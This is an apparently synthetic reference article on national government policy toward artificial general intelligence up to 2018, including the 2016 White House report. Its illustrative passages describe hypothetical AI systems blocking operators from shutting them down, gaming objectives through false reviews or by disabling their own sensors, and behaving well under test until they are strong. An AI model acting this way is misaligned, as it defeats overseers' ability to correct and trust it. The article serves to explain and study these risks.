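# Government policy on artificial general intelligence before 2019

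## What counts as policy on general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Between 2016 and 2018, dozens of governments published their first national AI strategies, which set countrywide goals for AI, usually in research, industry, skills and ethics. Most of these strategies concerned software for particular jobs, such as reading medical scans or steering cars. A few also discussed AGI, and fewer still proposed any action on it.

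"Policy" is a loose word for these documents. Some were laws, some bound only civil servants, and many were not binding. The same terms also had different meanings in different documents.

### The terms

Narrow AI performs specific tasks in a defined domain, such as translation or playing the board game Go. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) offers a practical test for it. If the context or instructions change slightly, a person usually has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system before it works well again.

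General AI would adapt to change by itself. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), a survey from the Australian National University, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) has a stricter definition, which covers "all or almost all cognitive tasks". It distinguishes AGI from "general-purpose AI", which only has to handle a variety of tasks. A chatbot that drafts letters and writes code is general-purpose, but it may still fall well short of a person at other tasks.

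Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* lists a dozen names for advanced systems, including "human-level AI" and "strong AI", which some government documents prefer. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects competing definitions. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition requires systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could take over essentially any industrial or military work that needs human intelligence. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Others object to a single line between narrow and general AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead proposed five degrees of generality, the highest of which covers all human cognitive tasks. The simpler split between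 narrow and general is enough for documents from 2016 to 2018, because the White House used it in October 2016.

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system far more capable than people in almost every cognitive domain. A general AI might do the work of a competent chemist or tax lawyer, whereas a superintelligence would outperform the best people in both fields.

One proposed route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which a system substantially changes its own software so that each version can build a better one. In the argument Everitt and colleagues set out, a more capable system can reach almost any goal more easily, so a system with goals has a reason to upgrade itself. The upgraded version is better at finding further upgrades, and if the pace keeps rising past some critical level of ability, the result is an "intelligence explosion". Walsh, writing in 2016, doubted several of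 these steps. He argued that researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence, and growth can look explosive on one scale and steady on another. Thinking faster does not necessarily make a system more able, since a dog that thought a thousand times faster would still lose at chess. He also saw no obvious reason why the human level should be the threshold, and thought each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Everitt and colleagues judged these objections far from conclusive, partly because a machine might think so much faster than people that it did a millennium of mental work in a day. They also conceded that there was little consensus on whether any of this would happen.

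Value alignment means making a system's goals match what its designers or users want. A program told to raise a firm's customer ratings might learn to post false ones, which would meet the target without giving the firm what it wanted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, so designers cannot count on systems to develop good goals as they get smarter. Whose values a system should follow is also a political question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, and these can conflict.

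Near-term risk is harm from systems already in use or soon to be, such as bias, accidents, lost jobs or breaches of privacy. For example, a bank's loan software could learn from past decisions to turn down sound applicants from one district. Long-term risk is harm from general AI or superintelligence that may exist later, above all loss of human control. For example, a general system running a power grid could block its operators from shutting it down because it cannot meet its targets while it is off.

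"Long-term" refers here to a kind of system, whenever it might arrive. Most people who wrote about general AI in these years expected it to take decades, and the surveys that Everitt and colleagues gathered gave them reason to. Among 21 attendees at a 2009 conference on AGI, the median guess for a superhuman system was 2045. In a larger survey of 550 people, the medians for different groups fell between 2040 and 2050. When Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would do every task better than human workers, the median was 2061. Individual answers ran from a few years to never. Everitt and colleagues did not think these dates justified waiting, though a minister could read them that way. They compared the case to earthquakes, where a city may require stronger buildings even when the chance of a quake is fairly low.

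### Kinds of document and what they bind

A statute, passed by a legislature, has the most force. It can bind private companies as well as officials, and courts apply it until the legislature changes it. It is also more likely than anything else on the list to survive a change of government. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that a president cannot repeal or amend a statute alone but can immediately revoke a predecessor's executive orders (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump "Undo"?, & More from CRS*).

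An executive order is a written directive from the US president. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *Executive Orders: An Introduction*, it may have the force of law, but only if it rests on a power the president actually holds. Officials and agencies must act on it. The CRS report *Executive Orders: Issuance, Modification, and Revocation* says orders usually affect private individuals only indirectly. Orders can also be short-lived. The CRS report *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* traces a rule requiring federal contractors to tell employees that they need not join a union. A Republican president imposed it, Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009.

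A government strategy sets out what ministers intend. It can steer departments and the money they already control, but a company that ignores it breaks no law. Because the government writes the strategy itself, no formal reply is expected, and a later government can drop the plan. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2018 that strategies usually included large financial incentives, such as grants and tax concessions, and a preliminary treatment of ethical, legal and social issues, with detailed legislative proposals to come later.

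A research plan is narrower and sets out which subjects public funding bodies should favour. Those bodies must follow it as far as their budgets allow. Scientists are not obliged to work on the favoured subjects, though funding is a fairly good incentive to do so. The plan does not normally provide that funding, which has to come through the ordinary budget.

In most places, a parliamentary resolution only records the chamber's opinion. The European Parliament's resolutions can do more. It cannot normally introduce legislation itself, but Article 225 of the EU treaty, in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016), allows it to request a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, by a majority of all its members. If the Commission makes no proposal, it must give its reasons. According to *The European Parliament as legislator*,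 the Commission must reply within three months. If it agrees, it must make a proposal within a year or include one in the following year's work programme. If it refuses, it must include an analysis of possible alternatives.

The Commission must answer a request from the Parliament for legislation but may refuse it, as EU Reporter (2017) explained when the Parliament voted on robotics. The record since then gives little reason to expect a request to lead to a law. *Parliament's right of initiative*, the European Parliament's summary of its own complaint, found that most of the legislative requests the Parliament had adopted since 2011 had led to nothing.

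Parliamentary committee reports matter most in the British case. A select committee, a standing group of members who examine a department or a subject, takes evidence and makes recommendations. The *2014 Osmotherly Rules*, the government's guidance for civil servants who deal with these committees, states that a committee formally reports to its House and not to the government, even though most recommendations are aimed at ministers. Departments "should aim" to respond to committees of either House within two months. Replies on complex subjects may take longer, but should be delayed more than six months only in exceptional circumstances. The reply may be a formal paper presented to Parliament, a letter or memorandum to the committee, or a statement in the chamber.

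The duty to reply is a convention that a government can fail to follow, and even a prompt reply may reject every recommendation. The UK Parliament's *Government response to the decision made by the Home Affairs Committee*, a procedural note, says that the government is "expected" to answer within two months. Its similar note on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Government response to the decision made by the Joint Committee*, records an undertaking to reply to most reports but adds that there is no obligation. In a June 2026 debate in Westminster Brief's *Point of Order*, a committee chair complained that the health department's answer to a report on cosmetic procedures, due on 18 April, had still not arrived. The Deputy Speaker agreed that the convention was "long-standing and well-understood".

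An advisory report is a non-binding study for a government or parliament, usually written by outside scientists, academies or appointed panels. Nobody has to reply to it unless whoever ordered the study promised to. Its influence depends on whether officials include its proposals in one of the stronger documents. Readers can easily mistake a panel's view for a government's.

### A scale of commitment

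The kind of document determines whom it can bind, but not its level of commitment on general AI in particular. The six-step scale for that commitment is this reference's own, and no government used it. All the sentences in the right-hand column are invented.

| Step | What the document contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mention of general AI | "Machine learning will help our hospitals read scans sooner." |
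| 1 | General AI named or defined | "General AI, a machine able to do all the mental work of a person, does not yet exist." |
| 2 | A long-term risk stated | "People might be unable to correct or switch off a general AI with the wrong goals." |
| 3 | Research or monitoring recommended | "The science ministry should track progress towards general AI and fund work on its control." |
| 4 | Money, a responsible body or a deadline attached | "The Technology Office will spend 20 million crowns on this work and report by 1 June." |
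| 5 | A binding rule | "No person may operate a general AI without a licence from the Safety Authority." |

A document's rating is the highest step that any passage in it reaches, even if it skips the steps below. Funding counts only if it is for work on general AI, so a billion for AI research at large does not raise a strategy's rating. A committee's recommendation for a licensing law is rated no higher than step 3, because the committee cannot enact the law. A statute that only defines general AI is rated at step 1, even though it has legal force.

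The scale's weakness is that it measures words and resources, not effects. A government could fund an office for general AI that never produced a useful finding, and its strategy would still be at step 4. The scale is just as likely to underrate useful work. Everitt and colleagues compared the research agendas of several AI safety groups and found that the connection to general AI had "all but vanished" in the one from the University of California, Berkeley. Yet that agenda covered several of the same research problems as the others, including security against attackers and decisions that people can understand. A government that paid for such research without naming general AI would stay at step 0, however much the results later helped. Step 1 also doesn't account for attitude, so a strategy that mentions general AI to dismiss it ranks the same as one that makes it a national goal.

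### Why the period ends in 2018

Most of the first wave of national AI strategies had been published by the end of 2018. When Everitt and colleagues surveyed the field in May of that year, they remarked that public policy on AGI could be said not to exist. China had already announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, South Korea and Japan had begun large investment programmes, Britain had started on a national framework, and the European Commission had yet to produce its own. Many countries published later, so the cutoff is inexact, but by the end of 2018 the larger powers had shown, at least in outline, what they thought an AI policy should contain.

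Policy and technology both changed soon afterwards. In May 2019 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted common principles on AI that later strategies could borrow from. OpenAI released GPT-2, a program that wrote passable prose on almost any subject, in February 2019, and ChatGPT in November 2022. *Generative AI vs. AGI* observed in 2023 that, until very recently, every AI system in practical use had been so plainly narrow that no serious researcher claimed otherwise. In May 2024 *How Far Are We From AGI* placed the leading systems of the day on the first of its three levels of AGI, which it labelled "embryonic".

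Governments returned to the subject after these systems had been built. The countries at the 2023 AI safety summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned a series of reports. Bengio and colleagues continued the series in 2026, with an advisory panel from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The officials who wrote the strategies of 2016 to 2018 had no such systems to react to. If they mentioned general AI, it was because someone had persuaded them that a government document should cover a technology that did not yet exist.

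## Official interest before mid-2016: from state research programmes to AlphaGo

Governments funded research on broad machine intelligence for decades before they treated it as a danger. In those years, officials worried that the money might be wasted, and disappointments in Britain, Japan and the United States made them wary of projects with general aims. Concern about machines that might surpass people came later, mostly from outside government.

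### State programmes, 1973–1993

In the early 1970s Brian Flowers, head of Britain's Science Research Council, wanted an outsider's opinion to help him decide which requests for AI funding to grant. He asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids. Lighthill said in *Artificial Intelligence* that he would describe only how the field looked to a lay person after two months of reading and talking to researchers.

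Lighthill divided the field into automation of practical jobs, computer models of the brain, and a middle ground, chiefly robot building, that researchers hoped would connect the two. He thought the practical work and the brain models deserved support, but that the middle ground, which included work on general-purpose robots, had fallen far short of what researchers had promised. His main technical reason was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program plans ten steps ahead with thirty choices at each step, there are 30^10 possible sequences, or about 590 trillion, so a method that works on a toy problem can fail completely on a real one.

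John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who gave AI its name, argued in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the scheme left out the field's main subject, which he described as problem solving itself, studied apart from any application and any brain. The volume that the Council published, *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), included replies from other critics, among them Donald Michie, whose group at Edinburgh built robots. But the Council, the main source of money for British university science, went on to withdraw support from AI research at all but a few universities. The survey can fairly be counted as a cause of those cuts, since Flowers had ordered it to guide such decisions. Large-scale funding returned in 1983, when the Alvey programme, a response to Japan, committed about £350 million of public and industrial money to advanced computing.

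Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started the Fifth Generation Computer project in 1982. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, over ten years, with around 100 young engineers. They built machines for logical inference. Given that every ferry needs a licence and that a certain boat is a ferry, such a machine would infer that the boat needs a licence. Many processors would make such inferences at once. At the start of the project, the Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro summarised its goals as hardware and software for "knowledge information processing". Shapiro (1992) recalled a second goal, national prestige, because Japan wanted to refute the charge that it only exploited knowledge from abroad. Both goals were broad, but neither amounted to building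 a machine equal to a person.

The engineers built working parallel computers, but by 1992 the computer industry had moved in another direction. In *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, Haridi and Sundström judged the project more scientific than industrial. Most of its software ran only on its own hardware, so researchers elsewhere could hardly use the software or report its faults. At a 1992 workshop, one speaker after another urged two MITI officials to keep the project's institute open longer, which Shapiro likened to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare". MITI closed the project in March 1993, after a final year of evaluation and tidying up.

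The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly to meet the Japanese challenge. It spent roughly $1 billion over a decade to develop machines that could see, understand speech and reason. The demonstration projects were a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a battle-management system for the Navy. The vehicle followed a test road at modest speed. In 1987 a new head of DARPA's computing office, the mathematician Jacob Schwartz, doubted that AI was ready for such aims and cut AI funding sharply. More of the money then went to fast parallel computers, where progress was easier to measure.

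The Japanese project is a documented cause of the British and American programmes that followed it. The evidence is weaker that the disappointments gave officials a lasting distaste for general aims, though the move towards narrower and more measurable work is consistent with this. Nobody closed any of these programmes out of concern that the machines might become dangerous.

### Congress and machines beyond human capacity

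The US Congress discussed that possibility in 2003, while working on a bill about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), the record of a House Committee on Science hearing on 9 April, includes a briefing for members on a magazine article by Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together might make humans an endangered species. According to the briefing, many experts thought this better suited to science fiction.

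Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, asked the four witnesses how many years it would take nanotechnology to produce an intelligence beyond that of any known human. The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered 26, and the chemist Vicki Colvin 45. Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, answered 25 to 30 and was surprised that anyone had asked. The political theorist Langdon Winner hoped it would never happen, and wondered why public money should help to produce "an eventual race of post-humans". The answers are of very little use as forecasts, because Sherman had told the witnesses to choose a period long enough that nobody would hold them to it.

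The exchange affected the bill. On 1 May the committee adopted Sherman's amendment to include "nonhuman intelligence" in research on the technology's social effects, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003). It voted down his proposal to reserve 5 percent of the research budget for such questions, an idea he had taken from Colvin. The act became law on 3 December 2003. As codified in the United States Code's *Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2018), it requires the national nanotechnology programme to ensure that officials consider ethical and social concerns, including the possible development of "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The programme must fund research on these concerns and hold public discussions. The act also ordered a one-time study of responsible development, with AI as one of six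 listed subjects.

This was 13 years before the first national AI strategies. The act reaches step 4 on the scale of commitment because it gave the work a responsible body and a deadline. Its legally binding duty could support a rating of step 5, but it only requires officials to study and consider, and doesn't stop anyone from building anything. The phrase is also loose, since it could describe a pocket calculator, which exceeds human capacity at arithmetic. Only the hearing makes it clear that Sherman meant something much more general.

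Little came of the clause. The National Research Council, the working arm of the US national academies, was given the study, and its *Statement of Task* repeated the act's list, including AI. The law had set a deadline of 10 June 2005, but the review, *A Matter of Size*, came out in 2006. Its committee explained that its analysis of responsible development had focused on research into the environment, health and safety. That was a reasonable priority, because tiny particles were already on sale in consumer products and two experiments on rodents had found that carbon nanotubes had unusual toxic effects in the lungs. At the committee's workshop, the head of the programme's coordination office reported $38.5 million for safety research and $42.6 million for ethical and legal issues and public communication. Together these made up 8 percent of federal spending on nanotechnology, more than the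 share Sherman had failed to secure, but his question about intelligence got much less attention than the particles did.

The clause was still in the 2018 edition of the Code. The act's spending authorisations for agencies ended with the 2008 fiscal year, but many of its provisions have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. The United States therefore had a law about AI beyond human capacity throughout the first wave of national strategies.

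The better-known early notice is *Nanotechnology*, a March 2007 study from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee. It appeared under the name of Jim Saxton, the committee's senior House Republican, but Foresight Institute's *Visionary congressional report on nanotechnology* identifies the economist Joseph V. Kennedy as its apparent author. The study takes four generations of nanotechnology from a government scientist and adds a fifth, "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)", in which scientific progress becomes self-reinforcing and makes society unrecognisable. According to the study, such predictions assume that competition will keep driving technology forward, that intelligent machines will start to make discoveries too complex for people, and that technology can solve most present problems, including scarcity and disease.

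The mathematics in this passage is wrong. It defines the singularity as the point that every exponential curve eventually reaches, where growth becomes almost infinite, but no exponential curve has such a point. A quantity x that grows in proportion to its own size, so that dx/dt = kx, is finite at every date. To become infinite at a definite date, it has to grow faster, for example in proportion to its square. Then dx/dt = kx², and x reaches infinity at time 1/(kx₀) from a starting value x₀. Machines that speed up the research that improves them might provide the feedback needed for this faster growth. The second assumption suggests such feedback, but the study never connects it to the curve.

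The study later responds to Joy's fear of a superior intelligence that "may not act solely in our interest". It argues that the benefits of technology had vastly outweighed its dangers, that society had eventually found ways to manage even the worst of those dangers, and that it was hard to see how anyone could avoid this one without giving up the benefits of automation. The appeal to history is weak because earlier tools did not have goals of their own or outthink the people managing them. The study still belongs at step 2 because it states a long-term risk, if only to play it down. It also observes that policymakers had "relatively little serious debate" about long-term threats to humanity's existence.

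The study's reply to Joy contained no proposal on AI for Congress to adopt or reject, and no known law or budget line resulted from it. Sherman continued to raise the subject more or less alone. In *Engineered Intelligence*, a speech he later updated, Sherman (2007) called it more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons and said he had urged DARPA to avoid building computers with self-awareness, "or at least ambition". He also claimed that the 2003 witnesses had agreed on roughly 25 years, though only two of the four had done so. He was still raising the subject in June 2026, when *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026) proposed a non-binding statement that the government should work with AI companies on research to control self-preservation and self-replication in their systems.

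### From *Superintelligence* to AlphaGo, 2014–2016

Few other politicians shared Sherman's worry, but from 2014 it had famous advocates. In the summer of that year Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher behind the orthogonality thesis, published *Superintelligence*. He argued that an intelligence explosion might put one machine so far ahead that no rival could catch up, and that it could then shape the future to suit its own goal. The machine might behave well in tests while it was weak and change once it was strong. Bostrom concluded that researchers had to work out how to control such a machine before anyone built one, because there might be no second attempt. The book is a chain of conditional arguments without experiments, and Bostrom was openly unsure when such a machine might be built.

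Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had its clearest documented effect on the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who recommended it to his Twitter followers in August 2014 and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and that he leaned towards some national or international oversight. The book's influence on governments is harder to trace. Bostrom addressed diplomats at a UN event in October 2015, but an official who later wrote "superintelligence" in a document without citing a source could have picked the word up from him, from Musk or from a newspaper.

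The physicist Stephen Hawking had warned about AI before the book came out. In a newspaper article of May 2014, he, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two other physicists wrote that success in creating AI might be the last big event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. That December he told the BBC that full AI could spell the end of the human race. Hawking and Musk offered no new evidence, but officials had heard of them. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, cited Hawking on general AI in an opinion of May 2017.

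The open letter of January 2015 was much milder. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks to humanity, published it after a conference in Puerto Rico, and thousands of people signed it, including Hawking, Musk and many leading AI researchers. It called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and did not mention extinction. An attached list of research priorities began with near-term subjects such as jobs, liability for driverless cars and software verification, and went on to the control of much more capable systems. Musk gave $10 million for such research. People could sign the letter without accepting Bostrom's argument, which helps to explain why so many did and made it easier for officials to take seriously. The letter had a documented influence on one official report, which the Pentagon's scientific advisers produced in January 2017 after the Pentagon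 asked them a question about it.

In March 2016, AlphaGo gave officials a public demonstration of progress in AI. The program, built by Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in Seoul. Many experts had expected such a victory to take another decade. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so Lighthill's combinatorial explosion is even worse in Go than in chess. AlphaGo reduced the problem with two neural networks, programs that learn from examples. One suggested a few promising moves. It was trained on millions of positions from human games and then improved by playing against itself. The other estimated who was winning, so the program did not have to follow each line of play to the end.

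The match showed that machine learning could handle a search problem that had long seemed intractable. It did not show general intelligence, because AlphaGo could only play Go. South Korea's government nevertheless announced a large AI investment two days after the last game, and its president publicly credited the "AlphaGo shock". The match's influence on that funding decision is unusually well documented, but this is not evidence that the government was concerned about controlling AI. The evidence that the match influenced the US government is weaker. The White House announced a series of public workshops on AI on 3 May, seven weeks after the match, but officials may well have started planning them before it began.

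## The White House report of October 2016

The White House workshops of 2016 led to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The report defined general AI, described how people might lose control of it, and concluded that this danger should have little effect on current policy. It made 23 recommendations and came out on 12 October, alongside a separate plan for federal AI research. John Holdren, Barack Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, signed the cover letter.

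### How officials wrote the report

The National Science and Technology Council coordinates science policy across the US executive branch. In May 2016 it set up a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence to advise on policy, improve coordination between agencies and follow the technology's progress. Ed Felten, a deputy chief technology officer, and Michael Garris, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, chaired it. Twenty departments and agencies had seats, including the Department of Defense, the CIA and the Social Security Administration.

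Between 24 May and 7 July, the White House science office held five public workshops with universities and other hosts. They covered law and governance (Seattle), social good (Washington), the future of AI (Palo Alto), safety and control (Pittsburgh), and social and economic effects (New York). More than 2,000 people attended, and over 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online.

The Pittsburgh workshop, held with Carnegie Mellon University on 28 June, came closest to the subject of general AI. The speakers included Dario Amodei, first author of the new paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and later a founder of the AI company Anthropic. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. It might also knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or put a wet mop in an electrical socket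 while experimenting. Andrew Moore, the university's dean of computer science, argued that inspecting AI systems was not enough because they were too opaque, so developers should list the bad outcomes they could think of and build a test for each. Other speakers wanted AI developers to learn from the engineers who make aircraft, bridges and power plants safe.

### Advice from outside government

The science office also published a request for information in June. It received 161 responses by 22 July and released them on 6 September. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects excerpts from the responses that discuss long-term risk. MIRI, a Californian non-profit that studies how to control very capable AI, chose excerpts relevant to its own work, so they show the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

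Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, at Oxford, proposed four research topics that it considered ready to start:

- Scalable oversight means keeping a system on course when people can check only a little of its work.
- Interruptibility means removing a system's incentive to resist when people try to stop it.
- Work on reward hacking would prevent a system from meeting the letter of its objective in a destructive way.
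- Value learning means inferring what people want from their behaviour, even when they do not behave rationally.

The cleaning robot raises some of the same problems, so officials who doubted that superintelligence was coming could accept the institute's list more easily.

MIRI sent in responses from two of its researchers. Nate Soares worried that a system might pursue its programmed goals "all too well" when those were not the goals its designers had in mind. He wrote that this had little to do with machines becoming conscious and rebelling, as in films. Andrew Critch thought that machine-learning researchers were too used to building something and seeing what happened, and should learn from computer security, where people spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems. Even so, Soares advised against broad regulation, because experts were very uncertain about the future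 and AI could do a lot of good in the meantime. He preferred research and, in the long run, incentives for companies and countries to cooperate instead of racing each other.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, was more sceptical. Stephen Smith wrote on its behalf that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence as Bostrom had described it, and that victories like AlphaGo's had given people the false impression that AI had general ability. But he also called for a funded discipline of AI safety engineering. He suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, because machines in high-speed trading already acted faster than people could supervise them. On this point the AAAI was more open to restrictions than MIRI.

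The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, dismissed the long-term risk. Tim Day, who wrote for its technology centre, argued that fears of rogue AI assumed machines could acquire a will and consciousness of their own, and that the proper concern was how people might misuse AI. This does not answer Soares's argument, which does not require machines to be conscious. A program can post false reviews to raise a firm's ratings without having a will of its own.

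Some other responses departed from the usual pattern, in which charities worried about general AI and companies did not. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, asked officials not to use alarming language about a risk that nobody could quantify. According to the National Science and Technology Council, respondents generally agreed that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time. MIRI gave the same advice, so the absence of such regulation from the report does not show that officials had ignored the people most concerned about general AI.

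### The reasoning on general AI

The National Science and Technology Council defined general AI as a "notional future" system whose behaviour appears at least as intelligent as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks". The definition depends on what a system can do, not on whether it thinks or feels. It is also demanding, because a machine that could outdo most lawyers and chemists but could not plan a child's birthday party would not meet it.

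The officials then described a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and said that attempts to reach general AI by extending narrow systems had made little headway in many decades. A footnote suggests that this was because researchers solved each narrow problem with a mixture of common tools and algorithms made for that problem alone, so a solution to one did not carry over to the next. This was a reasonable description of AI in 2016, but it would no longer be a good guide to the future once one method began to work on many problems.

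The officials then forecast that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". They presented this as the consensus of private-sector experts, and said the Council's Committee on Technology agreed. Yet a footnote gives the range of expert opinion as 2030, then only 14 years away, to centuries away. The officials cited no source for either the consensus or the range. As a reason for caution, they noted that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, and it took 40 years. But experts can also be too pessimistic, as they had been about Go. Elsewhere in the report, officials noted that recent progress had surprised the field. On a standard test of image recognition, the best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, below the human rate of 5 percent.

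The officials wrote that an intelligence explosion could leave people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". They added that such an explosion was far from certain, and that machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually after it passed the human level. They contrasted the danger with a "more positive view", held by many researchers, of AI systems as safe and ethical assistants. The two views don't really conflict, because Soares and Bostrom also wanted safe assistants and were asking how to build them.

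The officials concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". They wrote that prudence required some attention to the possibility, but that these concerns should not be the main driver of public policy.

### The "same policies" argument

The distance of general AI was only part of the case for this conclusion. The officials also argued that the policies the government should adopt in the near to medium term, if the fears were justified, were "almost exactly the same" as those it should adopt if they were not. A person could accept this and still be very worried about superintelligence. The argument needs four premises:

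1. General AI is decades away, so the government has time.
2. The best preparation is to deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, while investing in research on more capable systems and how to manage them.
3. The government should do all this even if dangerous general AI never arrives.
4. Nothing else that the danger would call for has to start yet.

The officials stated or clearly implied the first three. They did not state the fourth, but the conclusion depends on it.

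The argument could fail for measures that are worthwhile only if the fears are justified. Suppose a measure costs c, brings a benefit a in any case, and brings an extra benefit b if the fears are justified. It is worthwhile when a + b > c if they are justified, and when a > c if they are not. These conditions give different results only when a < c < a + b, so the officials were in effect claiming that very few near-term measures fall in this range.

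Even a small probability that the fears are justified can matter for a measure inside the gap. Suppose a research programme on how to shut down a general AI costs $20 million, has ordinary uses worth $15 million, and would be worth another $500 million if the fears were justified. A government certain that the fears were baseless would refuse to fund it, but one that gave them a 2 percent chance of being justified would expect a benefit of $15 million + 0.02 × $500 million = $25 million, and should go ahead.

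Measures that take a long time to prepare are the most likely to be neglected, because the government cannot wait for proof before starting them.

When safety research has to begin depends on when general AI will arrive. Researchers told the National Science and Technology Council that major advances in computer science often took 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If methods for controlling general AI take 15 years, work can begin as late as 2046 for an arrival in 2061, but has to begin by 2025 for an arrival in 2040. For an arrival in 2030, the earliest date in the officials' footnote, work had to begin in 2015, a year before the report was published.

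The officials partly allowed for this by explicitly including research on longer-term capabilities in their argument. Recommendation 13 gives priority to basic and long-term AI research, and recommendation 19 asks AI and safety professionals to build a mature field of AI safety engineering. Much of this work would be useful in either case, since reward hacking, which is a nuisance in a cleaning robot, could be a disaster in a superintelligence. But neither recommendation mentions general AI or specifies a sum of money, and the stated reason for the long-term research is that private companies underinvest in it. MIRI wanted a theory for predicting the behaviour of a superintelligent machine before anyone switched it on, and a company that sells cleaning robots would have little use for such a theory. A government that took the fears seriously would probably fund the same broad subjects as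 one that did not, but with a different budget.

Monitoring is easier to justify without the long-term danger, because it is cheap and a government has economic and military reasons to follow AI anyway. But officials relied on companies to share what they knew, while warning that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive. If that happened, the government might have to compel companies to report. This would cost companies more and be harder to justify without the long-term danger, so a policy based only on nearer-term concerns could well omit it.

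Institutions also take years to build. Recommendations 20 and 21 call for a government-wide strategy on international engagement and closer exchanges with other countries, which would help on either view. Recommendation 5 would bring senior technical experts into regulatory decisions, and a government facing general AI would need them. However, the officials proposed no body to decide what to do if general AI seemed close, and no talks on avoiding the race that Soares had raised. The argument therefore supports their choice of subjects better than it supports how much they proposed to do about each.

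Bill Hibbard, a Wisconsin computer scientist, had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), he objected to the officials' remark that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. He thought a better comparison was the origin of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew this and did not want to alarm the public, though he had no evidence of their motives.

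Hibbard thought this underestimate had led to weak advice on openness. The officials had recommended open data standards, and transparency for certain AI systems that state and local governments buy with federal grants. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and methods of every advanced AI system, and the government to search for and analyse all powerful AI systems, as it already did for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Such measures would be excessive for biased loan software, but not for machines that might outthink everyone. He accepted that openness about methods could help bad people build dangerous AI, but said the Volkswagen emissions scandal showed that even respectable firms could hide wrongdoing in secret software. He also expected many objections that openness would harm competitive positions, and answered only that the government should defend the public's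 right to know.

He argued that minds have a physical basis, so technology would inevitably produce brains as good as ours and then better ones. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't establish when this would happen, and the officials' argument was mostly about timing. He also feared inequality, because people who could afford larger artificial brains would use them to become even richer, until ordinary humans could no longer follow the most important policy discussions.

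Obama made the officials' argument less formally in an interview with *Wired*, which MIRI quoted. He said general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. But he thought it somewhat prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". He said that if it was coming in three decades, or five, or ever, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it approaching and work out what to do.

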